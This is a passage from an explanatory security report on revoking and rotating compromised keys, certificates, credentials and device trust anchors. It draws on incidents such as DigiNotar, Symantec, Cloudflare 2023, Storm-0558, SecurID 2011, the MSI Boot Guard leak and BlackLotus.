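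The cut-off has to be earlier than the theft. If the thief has had the key since June, a false certificate he logged in July will pass under any later cut-off. But it will be in the public logs, where the bank can find it and ask browser makers to block it. In 2011 there were no such logs, and nobody could say which certificates DigiNotar had issued or when, so immediate removal was the only safe choice. Immediate removal is still the only safe choice for software that does not check timestamps.

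### Symantec, Entrust and later removals

Browser makers have since removed much larger authorities for repeatedly failing to follow the rules. No one had stolen their keys, so browser makers could give the authorities' customers time to switch to another one.

| Authority | Time from announcement to first refusals in Chrome | Certificates that Chrome refused |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (2011) | none | all |
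| Symantec (2017–2018) | 81 days for new certificates, about seven months for old ones | all, in stages |
| Entrust (2024) | 138 days | those issued from 12 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (2025) | 62 days | those issued after 31 July 2025 |

In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. An investigation then found more than 30,000 improperly issued certificates, according to HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017). Browser makers and authorities debated the matter at length before settling on a plan in July 2017. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced the plan more widely on 11 September and said it gave customers reasonable time to move to new, independently operated systems.

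The plan withdrew trust in stages instead of waiting for old certificates to expire. Chrome first refused certificates issued after 1 December 2017, to stop Symantec's old systems from issuing any more, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. In April 2018 it began to refuse those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest. It later refused those issued between these dates. The removal also covered Symantec's other brands, including Thawte, VeriSign, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. Some site owners had still not replaced their certificates that April, when Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that their sites would stop working. By then Symantec had left the business, having sold its certificate authority to DigiCert, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017).

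Ristić (2024) wrote in *Entrust in Trouble* that Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, had had recurring problems with Mozilla and other root store operators since 2020. A few hours after he published this, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. Google later set the date at 12 November, to coincide with a major Chrome release. Customers could go on using their existing certificates, and Entrust offered them ways to continue after that.

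In 2025 Google removed Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in the same way, after what it called a pattern of concerning behaviour. According to Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Chrome still accepts a certificate from either company if its earliest timestamp is from 31 July 2025 or before.

The removals of 2026 are mostly routine. Under Mozilla's *Root CA Lifecycles*, Firefox stops accepting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, with a transition schedule for the oldest. Keys created before 2006 reached their limit in April 2025, and those from 2006 and 2007 in April 2026. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* (Wilson, 2026) also cites requests from the authorities themselves as a reason for that month's changes. Chrome is retiring roots as well. DigiCert told customers that certificates issued before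 1 July 2026 would remain valid until they expired, but that anyone renewing after that date would have to use a root that Chrome still accepted. DigiCert keeps its business, and its customers only have to change roots. Like short certificate lifetimes, the age limit works against thefts that nobody has noticed, but only once the key is 15 years old.

### Whether an authority can be too big to remove

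After Mozilla removed DigiNotar, several of its readers asked why it still trusted Comodo, which one called "too-big-to-fail". Mozilla replied that Comodo had reported its break-in promptly. Another reader defended the decision, arguing that removing an authority that had admitted its mistake would teach others to hide theirs. Both arguments are reasonable, but we can't tell from either what Mozilla would have done if Comodo had behaved as DigiNotar did.

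Symantec's removal shows that browser makers can remove a very large authority completely. It also supports part of the objection, since Symantec's customers got months of notice and DigiNotar's got none. But the number of certificates explains only part of the delay. Adam Langley of Google counted only 183 certificates that DigiNotar had issued through the intermediate authorities under its own root. The Dutch government still needed several weeks to replace its certificates because its automated systems depended on them, and it asked Microsoft to wait.

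Months of notice would be dangerous after a theft, because the thief could impersonate any website in the meantime. Browser makers could now use timestamps to refuse every certificate a large authority issued after the theft, while accepting its existing customers' certificates until they expired. Under current rules, a newly issued certificate lasts at most 200 days. The removals of Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock show that Chrome can apply such a cut-off. Nobody has yet tried it against a thief who held a large authority's key. In that case, browser makers would have to choose the cut-off date within hours, and they might not know when the theft took place.

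## Rotating keys and credentials

Most stolen credentials are the passwords, access tokens and signing keys that a company's own programs use to authenticate one another. The company can rotate these itself, without involving certificate authorities or browser makers.

To rotate a secret, the owner issues a new one and revokes the old one. The new secret keeps the owner's systems running, but the thief can keep using the old one until the owner revokes it. Many site owners skipped that step after Heartbleed.

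In a planned rotation, the owner lets the old and new secrets both work for a while so that everyone using the old one has time to switch. This overlap is harmless if nobody else has the old secret. After a theft, it gives the thief more time, so the owner has to revoke the old secret immediately and accept that anything still using it will fail.

### The root key change of October 2026

One of the slowest planned rotations is that of the Domain Name System (DNS) root key, which most internet users rely on without knowing it. DNS translates names, such as a bank's web address, into the numeric addresses that computers use. Internet providers and companies run servers called resolvers that look up these names for their users. Security extensions called DNSSEC add signatures to the answers, and a resolver can check them by following a chain of keys up to the single root key. Each resolver that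 makes these checks has its own copy of the public root key, much as a browser has its list of certificate authorities.

Nobody is known to have stolen the root key. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the usual reason for changing a key anyway, which is that attackers have more time to try to break it the longer it stays in use. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, originally planned to change the root key every three years, but it made the first change in 2018 and the second in October 2026. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, blame part of the delay on the pandemic, which disrupted the ceremonies where staff meet to use the key. ICANN also had to abandon a new key it made in 2023 because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the hardware that protected it.

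A presentation for DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, gives the dates for the current change.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears beside the old one |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should trust the new key |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | ICANN revokes the old key |

The 30 days between the first two dates are a precaution against key theft. A thief with the old root key could use it to announce a "new" key of his own. A resolver therefore starts to trust a new key only after it has seen the key, with a valid signature, for 30 days, so the thief would have to keep sending the resolver false answers for that long.

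ICANN left much more time than this because a resolver without the new key would stop working on the day of the change. It had planned the first change for October 2017, but postponed it by a year when reports from resolvers suggested that some did not have the new key. This time, according to Wessels and Arends, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one after about 500 days. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change was complete and had gone to plan, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that manages Japan's .jp names. ICANN had received reports of problems in some systems and was still assessing them.

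This timetable would be too slow to stop a thief. If someone had copied the old key just before January 2025, resolvers would have kept accepting it for two years, including three months after ICANN stopped using it. A few resolvers take even longer to drop old keys, and about 3.5 percent of those that report their keys still list the original root key, which ICANN revoked in 2019.

The overlap would have helped, though, if the old key had been stolen after most resolvers had learned the new one. ICANN could have revoked the old key early, and most resolvers would have kept working. Before February 2025, it would have had to choose between leaving a stolen key in use and cutting off the resolvers that had no other key.

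### Which credential to end first

After a theft, the owner can replace every secret and still fail to get rid of the thief. Many companies keep their passwords and keys in a vault, a program that gives them to other programs that present an access token. Suppose a thief has copied a token that can read a vault holding a database password and the key to a payment service. The company finds out and replaces one secret a day, starting either with the database password, which seems the most urgent, or with the token.

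| Day | Database first | Thief can still use | Token first | Thief can still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Replace database password | Token, new password, old payment key | Replace vault token | Old password, old payment key |
| Tuesday | Replace payment key | Token, new password, new payment key | Replace database password | Old payment key |
| Wednesday | Replace vault token | New password, new payment key | Replace payment key | Nothing |

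If the company replaces the database secret first, the thief uses the stolen token to read each new secret in the vault. By Wednesday evening the company has replaced everything on its list, but the thief has two working secrets. If the company revokes the token first, he can't read any of the replacements. He can still use the old secrets until the company revokes them, so it should finish the rotation within the hour if it can.

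A company with more secrets can work out the order by drawing an arrow from each credential to every other credential that its holder could read, reset or create. Before replacing a credential, the company revokes every credential with an arrow leading to it. In the example, arrows lead from the token to the password and the payment key, so the token comes first.

This method fails if the arrows form a loop. Suppose the vault also holds the password to a build server, the machine that assembles the company's software, and anyone who can log in to that server can read the vault token. If the company replaces only one of these credentials, a thief who has both can use the other to get the replacement. The company therefore has to revoke both before it replaces either, and no program can use the vault or the build server until it issues the replacements, which is why an emergency rotation often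 causes an outage.

The diagram also includes only the credentials the company knows about. A thief who could create accounts or tokens may have done so, and the company has to find and delete them before it puts new secrets where those accounts or tokens could access them.

### Trivy, February and March 2026

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known security flaws. The company Aqua Security maintains it on GitHub, a service where developers store code and run automated tasks on it. Many companies run Trivy automatically whenever they build their software, on machines that also hold passwords and keys.

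In late February 2026, attackers exploited a configuration error in Trivy's automated tasks and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials. It later found that the rotation had been incomplete and the attackers had kept their access through credentials that were still valid. These could have been credentials the team overlooked, or new ones that the attackers read during the rotation.

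The attackers came back on 19 March. They published a malicious version of Trivy and tampered with two add-ons that run or install it on GitHub. Users usually request a version of these add-ons by its label, and GitHub gives them whatever code the label points to. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels on one add-on, and all seven on the other, to malicious code. Companies that used these labels therefore ran the attackers' program the next time they built their software, even if they had changed nothing in their own settings.

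The program collected passwords, cloud credentials and private keys from the build machine and sent them to the attackers. It then ran the normal Trivy scan, so users saw the results they expected. The Trivy team found the attack within three hours, but one of the add-ons stayed dangerous for about twelve.

Aqua Security then called in Sygnia, a company that investigates break-ins. On 22 March, as Sygnia was starting work, the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public. They had regained access after the team thought it had shut them out. In response, Aqua locked down all the automated tasks, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organisation and began to move away from long-lived tokens. It said there was no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems.

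So the attackers had access, perhaps with interruptions, for at least three weeks after the first rotation. By then many other companies also had to rotate their credentials, a task Aqua had failed to complete. Aqua told users to treat every secret on an affected machine as stolen, and warned that attackers were already using stolen publishing tokens to spread malware through npm, a large public collection of software packages.

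### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare's rotation was much larger and had a smaller gap. In October 2023 an attacker broke into the support system of Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies, and took a token that gave access to Cloudflare. Cloudflare says it noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. It then set out to rotate every credential the attacker might have seen.

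Cloudflare missed four of the thousands of credentials it needed to change. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff left one service token and three service accounts (logins for programs rather than people) unchanged because they mistakenly thought nobody was using them. Even unused credentials should be changed, because they still work for a thief, and they are the easiest to revoke because nothing depends on them.

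The attacker began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the break-in. He used two of them to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and its bug database, where he looked up remote access, tokens and secret rotation, and read about its response to the Okta breach. On 16 November he created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep his access if Cloudflare closed the service account he was using. Six days later he installed a remote-control program on the server. He also gained access to the system that holds Cloudflare's source code.

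An automatic alert revealed the attacker on 23 November. Cloudflare closed the stolen service account 35 minutes later, took another 48 minutes to find the account he had created, and did not remove his remote-control program until the next day. If Cloudflare had closed only the stolen account, he would still have had two other ways in.

Cloudflare found no evidence that the attacker had reached customer data or its global network. But he had copied 76 collections of source code to the server, many of them about how the network works, so Cloudflare assumed he had taken them. It rotated all of its more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of him, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. He had also tried and failed to get into a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare sent the equipment there back to its manufacturers. They found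 nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway. This work was the company's highest priority for more than a month.

A little arithmetic shows why large rotations tend to leave something behind. Suppose a company has *n* credentials and overlooks each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it overlooks none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the company has 5,000 credentials and misses one in a thousand on average, its chance of replacing them all is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to miss no more than about one in 100,000. Real oversights are not independent, since a forgotten system may have several credentials, but careful staff with a long list will probably still miss some.

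Some systems avoid the list by refusing every token issued before a certain time. A forgotten token then stops working along with the rest, and the company learns about it when some program fails. Useful programs also fail until someone gives them new tokens. DigiNotar did much the same when it set its status server to treat every unknown serial number as revoked.

### A Microsoft key from 2016

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a signing key that Microsoft had created seven years earlier to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official American investigation, describes the group as linked to the Chinese government and concludes that the intrusion was preventable.

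When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft's identity system gives their browser a signed token. The mail server checks the signature and lets them in without asking for their password again. Anyone with the private signing key can make such tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords, and changing a password does not prevent this.

Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key kept working after that date. The company had automated key rotation for business accounts, while staff still rotated the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and did so infrequently. In 2021 one of these manual rotations contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped them. It had planned to extend the automated system to consumer accounts but had not yet done so, and staff received no alerts about the age of active keys.

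The stolen key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, also accepted tokens signed with it. Some customers had asked for a single list of the keys for consumer and business accounts, and Microsoft had not properly updated its software to tell the two apart. The key therefore gave access to almost any mailbox on Exchange Online. Storm-0558 used it on 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

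The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a more detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alerts for unusual activity. It contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into someone's device, and took ten days to work out that the group was signing its own tokens.

Microsoft then invalidated the key fairly quickly, although the Cyber Safety Review Board dates this to 24 June, two days before its date for the discovery. Other Microsoft systems had stored the results of earlier token checks and might have kept letting Storm-0558 in, so Microsoft had cleared those results by 27 June. It also replaced the key and invalidated old tokens. The group tried to make new tokens, failed, and went back to sending deceptive emails to its targets.

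Microsoft no longer signed anything with the stolen key, so every token signed with it had to come from the group. Microsoft could therefore search its logs for these tokens to identify the accounts that the group had targeted.

Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that saves a computer's memory when the system fails. Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. How the key was stolen matters for recovery, because a new key is safe only if the thief can't take it the same way. The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys.

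Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that the key was stolen in 2021, when the same group had access to its corporate network between April and August. Retiring the key in March 2021 as planned would have made it useless by 2023, whenever it was stolen, provided Microsoft's systems had also stopped accepting its signature. Planned rotation, like a short certificate lifetime, can protect against a theft that nobody has noticed. Rotation can also cause outages, as it did in 2021. Automation makes it easier to rotate keys often without causing one, and Microsoft already had automated rotation for business accounts.

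### Wrapping keys

Retiring the old key is harder when it encrypts data. A company with a large archive usually encrypts each file with a separate data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data keys with one wrapping key. It stores the wrapped data keys beside the files and keeps the wrapping key somewhere safer. To read a file, a program unwraps the file's data key and uses it to decrypt the file.

This makes the wrapping key quick to rotate. The company unwraps each data key with the old wrapping key, wraps it again with a new one, and leaves the files unchanged. Suppose the archive has a million files of 10 MB each, or 10 TB in all. The data keys, at 32 bytes each, total only 32 MB. A system that processes 500 MB per second could process the data keys in less than a tenth of a second, but would need about five and a half hours to re-encrypt the files.

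The cheap rotation leaves the data keys unchanged, however, so it does not help if the thief has already unwrapped them.

| What the thief has copied | New wrapping key only | New wrapping key, new data keys and re-encrypted files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping key | Protects the files | Protects the files |
| Wrapping key and wrapped data keys | Does not help | Protects the files |
| Wrapping key, wrapped data keys and encrypted files | Does not help | Protects only later files and changes |

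Both forms of protection depend on deleting the old copies. A backup from last month still contains data keys encrypted under the old wrapping key. If the thief finds the backup, he can unwrap those keys and decrypt any files the company has not re-encrypted, as well as the old versions in the backup.

The word "rotation" can therefore give owners a false sense of security. Some key-management services don't even rewrap the data keys. They use the new wrapping key only for new data and keep the old one so customers can still read older data. Rotating this way before a theft limits how much data depends on any one key, but doing it after a theft doesn't stop the stolen key from opening everything it opened before.

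### Changing the shares but not the secret

Some secrets are very hard to replace, such as a signing key whose public half is built into millions of devices. The owner can split such a key into shares and keep them on different machines, so that a thief has to break into several. But if the key stays in use for ten years, the thief has ten years to collect the shares. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues, 1995) proposes that the machines regularly replace their shares with new ones that represent the same secret, so that shares from different periods can't be combined to recover it.

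The method builds on an older scheme by the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir, which hides a number in a line on a graph. A small example uses only the numbers 0 to 10, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 11. Suppose the secret is 7, and the owner wants any two of three machines to be able to recover it. He picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*.

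Machine 1 gets *f*(1) = 10. Machine 2 gets *f*(2) = 13, which leaves 2, and machine 3 gets *f*(3) = 16, which leaves 5. Two points determine a line, so any two machines can work out where it starts. For machines 1 and 2 the formula is

secret = 2 · *f*(1) − *f*(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7.

One share alone says nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line through that point.

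At the end of the month, the machines add a second line to the first. It has a random slope but starts at zero, so the sum still starts at 7. No machine needs to hold the full second line. Each machine picks a random slope, multiplies it by each machine's number, including its own, and sends each result to the machine with that number. If they pick 2, 9 and 5, the slopes add up to 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Every machine adds the numbers it receives to its old share and then erases the old share.

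| Machine | Share in January | Amount added | Share in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The February shares of machines 1 and 2 still give 2 · 4 − 1 = 7. A thief who broke into machine 1 in January and machine 2 in February has the shares 10 and 1, and the formula gives him 2 · 10 − 1 = 19, which leaves 8. He can't correct the mistake without knowing the combined slope of the second line. If that slope is *r*, his result is 7 − 2*r*. Since *r* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, so is his result, and he learns nothing about the secret from the two shares.

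A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long and may need more than two shares to recover the secret. The 1995 design also lets the machines check one another's contributions, because a machine under the thief's control could otherwise send false amounts and ruin the new shares. The machines must erase their old shares, including any copies in backups. If machine 2 had kept its January share, the thief could have found it in February and combined it with the one he already had.

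Refreshing the shares changes neither the secret nor the public key, so nobody has to issue a new certificate or update a device. A developer might try something similar with model weights by changing them partway through a theft, so that the part already copied no longer fits the rest. But refreshing the shares helps only while the thief has too few of them to recover the secret. If he gets two in the same month, he has the secret, and the owner has to replace the key and get every verifier to reject the old one.

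## Replacing hardware tokens and keys built into devices

A company can rotate a database password because the database and the programs that use it can all store a new one. Some devices can't store a new secret. The manufacturer writes the secret into a sealed chip so that a thief can't easily extract it, which often also prevents the owner from changing it. If a thief gets the secret another way, such as from the manufacturer's records, the owner may have to replace a device that still works.

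### How a token makes its codes

Many companies ask employees to log in with a code from a small electronic token as well as a password. One of the best known is SecurID, from the American security company RSA. The token has a screen, a battery, a clock and a seed, which is a secret number that differs from token to token. The company's login server has a copy of the seed. Every minute or so, the token shows a new code:

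code = the last digits of *F*(seed, *n*)

Here *n* is the number of minutes since an agreed starting time, and *F* is a calculation that mixes the two numbers. The server does the same calculation and compares the results.

Suppose the seed is 37, *F* multiplies it by the minute number, and the code is the last two digits of the result. In minute 512 the token computes 37 × 512 = 18,944 and shows 44. A minute later it computes 18,981 and shows 81. Someone who saw both codes could get the seed by subtracting the first from the second, so real tokens use much longer seeds and a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse.

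A thief who has the seed can compute the token's code for this minute, or for any minute next year, on his own computer without the token. He usually also needs the employee's username and PIN, and he has to know whose token the seed belongs to. But the company bought the tokens to stop people who already had the username and PIN.

The company can change the server's copy of the seed in a moment, but it can't change the token's copy because the token has no network connection and nowhere to enter a new number. Changing only the server's copy would lock out the employee along with the thief, so the company has to give the employee a token with a different seed.

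### SecurID in 2011

RSA disclosed on 17 March 2011 that attackers had taken information about SecurID from its systems, and it sent advice to thousands of customers, according to testimony that RSA (2011) gave that October. Dark Reading's *RSA SecurID breach cost $66 million* pointed out that RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, did not explain exactly what the attackers had taken. Replacing tokens makes most sense if the stolen data included seeds.

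On 6 June, 81 days after the disclosure, Coviello confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Converge Digest's *RSA Comments on SecureID Breach* (2011) reports that Lockheed said it had stopped the attack and lost no data. By then Lockheed had begun replacing all its SecurID tokens, according to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*.

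RSA gave differing accounts of who else would get new tokens. Coviello told the Wall Street Journal that RSA was ready to replace them for "virtually every customer we have", as *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) reported. His letter to customers offered replacements only to those with "concentrated user bases", typically companies protecting intellectual property and internal networks. In July, David Goulden, the finance chief of RSA's parent company EMC, said that RSA had offered tokens to about a third of its customers. RSA offered extra monitoring to the other two-thirds, which mostly used SecurID to protect consumers' online banking.

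EMC's reason was that the attackers did not seem interested in consumers' money. That may have been true, but seeds are easy to copy, and a later buyer could have used them to steal from consumers.

According to Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million* (2011), the breach cost EMC $66.3 million from April to June, and EMC expected the cost to reach $81.3 million by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE (2011) put the number of affected tokens at 40 million. The cost per token depends on how many RSA replaced.

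| Tokens counted | Cost per token at $66.3 million | Cost per token at $81.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 million | $1.66 | $2.03 |
| One-third, or 13.3 million | $4.97 | $6.10 |

The second row assumes that a third of the customers had a third of the tokens and that all of them accepted the offer. Banks with many consumers probably had more tokens each than other customers, in which case RSA replaced fewer tokens than the row assumes, at a higher cost per token. Some of the money also went to monitoring, so neither row gives the price of a token. Reports also disagree on whether EMC's $66.3 million included the cost of securing RSA's own systems. Computerworld says it did not, while SiliconANGLE quotes Goulden as including it.

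These figures leave out the customers' own work. Customers had to register each new token on the login server, send it to an employee and collect the old one. If this took half an hour of staff time at $40 an hour, it cost $20 per token, or about $267 million for 13.3 million tokens, four times what EMC spent in those three months. The figures also leave out the risk from tokens that RSA never replaced, which kept using their old seeds until they wore out or the customer bought new ones.

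### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017, hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards turned out to be unsafe, and Estonia repaired most of them without making new ones. Each card has a chip with private keys, which the holder uses to log in to services and sign documents. A flaw in how the chip generated its keys meant that someone with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one. The flaw, discovered that August, affected around 800,000 cards, held by more than half of the country's 1.3 million people, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) from the Information System Authority (RIA).

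The same chip could also use keys based on elliptic curves, which the flaw did not affect. RIA and several Estonian companies wrote software that had the card generate an elliptic-curve key and obtain a new certificate for it. Holders could do this at home with a card reader. Estonia had let people renew certificates remotely since March 2016, according to a University of Tartu course page, so it already had a way to deliver the change.

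In November 2017 the police and border guard suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Holders updated about 330,000 cards in the following month. By the end of March 2018 they had updated 494,000, or 95 percent of the cards that people used electronically, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). This implies that about 26,000 cards in electronic use had not been updated. The government revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards, most of which must have belonged to people who never used the chip. Holders could still use these cards as identity and travel documents.

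RIA knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw, so remote renewal was safer than it would be after a theft. If a thief had a card's private key, and the renewal service used that key to recognise the card, the thief could request a new certificate in the holder's name. After a theft, the issuer can repair a card remotely only if the card holds another secret that the thief doesn't have.

### The Boot Guard keys leaked from MSI

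A token or identity card holds a secret that someone else's computer checks. For the keys that protect a computer as it starts, the manufacturer holds the private key, and every computer it has sold checks signatures made with that key. If the key is stolen from the manufacturer, the repairs must be made to computers in its customers' homes and offices.

Firmware is the software on a computer's main circuit board that runs before Windows or Linux. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of Windows, so Intel developed Boot Guard to check the firmware before it runs. At the factory, the computer's manufacturer programs a hash of its public key into the chipset. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and nobody knows a practical way to find another key with the same hash. When the computer starts, a program signed by Intel compares this hash with the hash of the public key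 supplied with the firmware. If they match, the program uses that key to check a signed file called the Key Manifest. The Key Manifest identifies a second key, which signs another file describing the genuine firmware.

In spring 2023, attackers broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published the data they had copied. The security company Binarly found that the data included private firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) quotes Binarly as saying it had detected one of the leaked keys on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies, so those companies' customers were at risk too.

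An attacker still needs a way to write firmware to the computer, but Boot Guard will accept that firmware if he signs it with the right leaked key. MSI can't change which key the computer accepts, because the hash is stored in chip fuses that the factory can set only once. An Intel paper quoted by Computing calls the policy "unalterable for the lifetime of a platform". The exposure window therefore lasts as long as the computer, unless the owner replaces the hardware.

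Binarly found both kinds of key in the leak. If only the second key had leaked, MSI might have recovered by signing a new Key Manifest that named a different second key, although the computer would also have needed a way to reject the old manifest, whose signature was still valid.

Intel made the setting permanent so that an attacker with full control of the computer could not replace the hash with one for his own key. Manufacturers can keep this protection and still prepare for key theft by programming in the hashes of several keys, each with its own fuse to disable it. They then have to store the spare private keys separately, because otherwise a thief may get all of them at once.

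### BlackLotus and the order of revocation

Secure Boot, which checks the programs that load after the firmware and before the operating system, is much easier to change than Boot Guard. It stores its keys and lists in memory that updates can rewrite.

| Part of Secure Boot | Usual controller | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | Computer's manufacturer | Authorises changes to the key exchange keys |
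| Key exchange keys | Microsoft, sometimes also the manufacturer | Authorise changes to the two lists |
| Allowed list (db) | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Certificates and programs that the computer may start |
| Forbidden list (dbx) | Microsoft | Certificates and programs that it must refuse |

BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023, gets past Secure Boot without a stolen key. Its operators need administrator rights or physical access to the computer, which they use to install an old copy of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. The copy has a known flaw, but its Microsoft signature is genuine, so the firmware accepts it. Microsoft therefore had to make millions of computers refuse something with a valid signature, as the owner of a stolen key must.

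Microsoft included a fix in its update of 9 May 2023 but left it switched off. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) explains why customers had to be careful about turning it on. There were too many old boot managers to list, so in April 2024 Microsoft began offering a way to block the certificate used to sign them all. This also blocks the boot manager the computer is using, unless the owner has already replaced it.

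Suppose a company forbids the old certificate on Monday and plans to install the new boot manager on Tuesday. When an employee restarts her computer on Monday evening, the firmware refuses the only boot manager on the disk and Windows does not start. Her recovery drive may not work either, because it has an old boot manager too. Microsoft's procedure avoids this by fixing the order:

1. Add Microsoft's 2023 certificate to the allowed list.
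2. Install a boot manager signed under that certificate.
3. Update recovery drives and other startup media.
4. Add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.

The software stops customers from applying the changes to the computer itself in the wrong order. Even when the changes were applied in the right order, some firmware could not store the new lists, and some virtual machines running on VMware's software failed to start. The revocation can't be undone while the computer uses Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk.

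Microsoft promised to give at least six months' notice before making the revocation compulsory. As of late August 2026, more than three years after the first fix, it had not announced a date. Until the revocation is compulsory, a computer whose owner has not applied it will accept the old boot managers. The delay leaves these computers vulnerable to BlackLotus, but BlackLotus needs access to each computer it attacks, whereas a faulty compulsory update could stop a very large number of computers from working at once.

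### Certificates that expire but still work

Secure Boot firmware ignores certificate expiry dates so, unlike on the web, expiry doesn't limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If the firmware checked the dates, computers would fail to start once a certificate expired, or whenever their clocks were badly wrong.

The security company ESET found flaws in 11 old shims, small programs that Microsoft signs so that Linux and other tools can start under Secure Boot. The flaws let an attacker bypass Secure Boot, even on a computer that had never used the software, by bringing his own copy of a shim. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) says the company reported the shims on 16 February and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, 113 days later. The certificate behind them expired on 27 June, but Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI* (2026)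 explains that a computer still accepts the shims if it has not received the revocation.

That certificate was one of several that Microsoft had to replace in 2026. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) gives the dates.

| Microsoft certificate from 2011 | Expiry date | Used to authorise |
|---|---|---|
| KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists |
| UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' startup programs, including shims |
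| Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot manager |

Computers without the new certificates still start and install ordinary updates. However, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), they can't get new revocations or fixes for the boot manager. Expiry therefore helps attackers, who can keep using old signed programs on these computers, while Microsoft can no longer block any that researchers later find to be vulnerable.

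Microsoft began distributing the replacement certificates in 2024 and was still doing so in November 2026, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026). @IT adds that the change unexpectedly caused some computers to prompt users for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. Microsoft does not send the new certificates to Windows versions that no longer receive updates. Collins (2026) reports in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that some older computers may also be unable to install them because their manufacturers no longer provide firmware updates.

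This was a planned rotation of keys that nobody is known to have stolen, and Microsoft still needed more than two years. If someone stole one of the new keys, Microsoft would have to prepare another replacement and install it on the same computers before it could safely revoke the stolen one.

### What a device needs for repair

A device that checks signatures has a trust anchor, which is a key or the hash of a key that it accepts without further checks. The manufacturer must be able to change this anchor after a theft without letting attackers do the same. A separate key for authorising changes makes this possible, provided the thief hasn't stolen that key too. In Secure Boot, the manufacturer's platform key authorises such changes, so Microsoft needs the manufacturer's help to replace its key exchange key.

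The next version of the Secure Boot standard should remove this dependence. *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* (Linington) describes a planned rule that lets an existing key exchange key authorise a new one. Microsoft could then update computers whose manufacturers have gone out of business. But a thief with the old key could also add their own key. The DNS root system reduces this kind of risk by making resolvers wait 30 days before trusting a new key.

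The device also needs a way to receive the change. The SecurID token had none, while Estonian cards could be updated whenever the holder put them in a reader, and Windows computers can be updated for as long as Microsoft and the manufacturer support them. Updates can still miss the devices that most need them, such as a recovery drive in a drawer or a computer that has been offline for a year.

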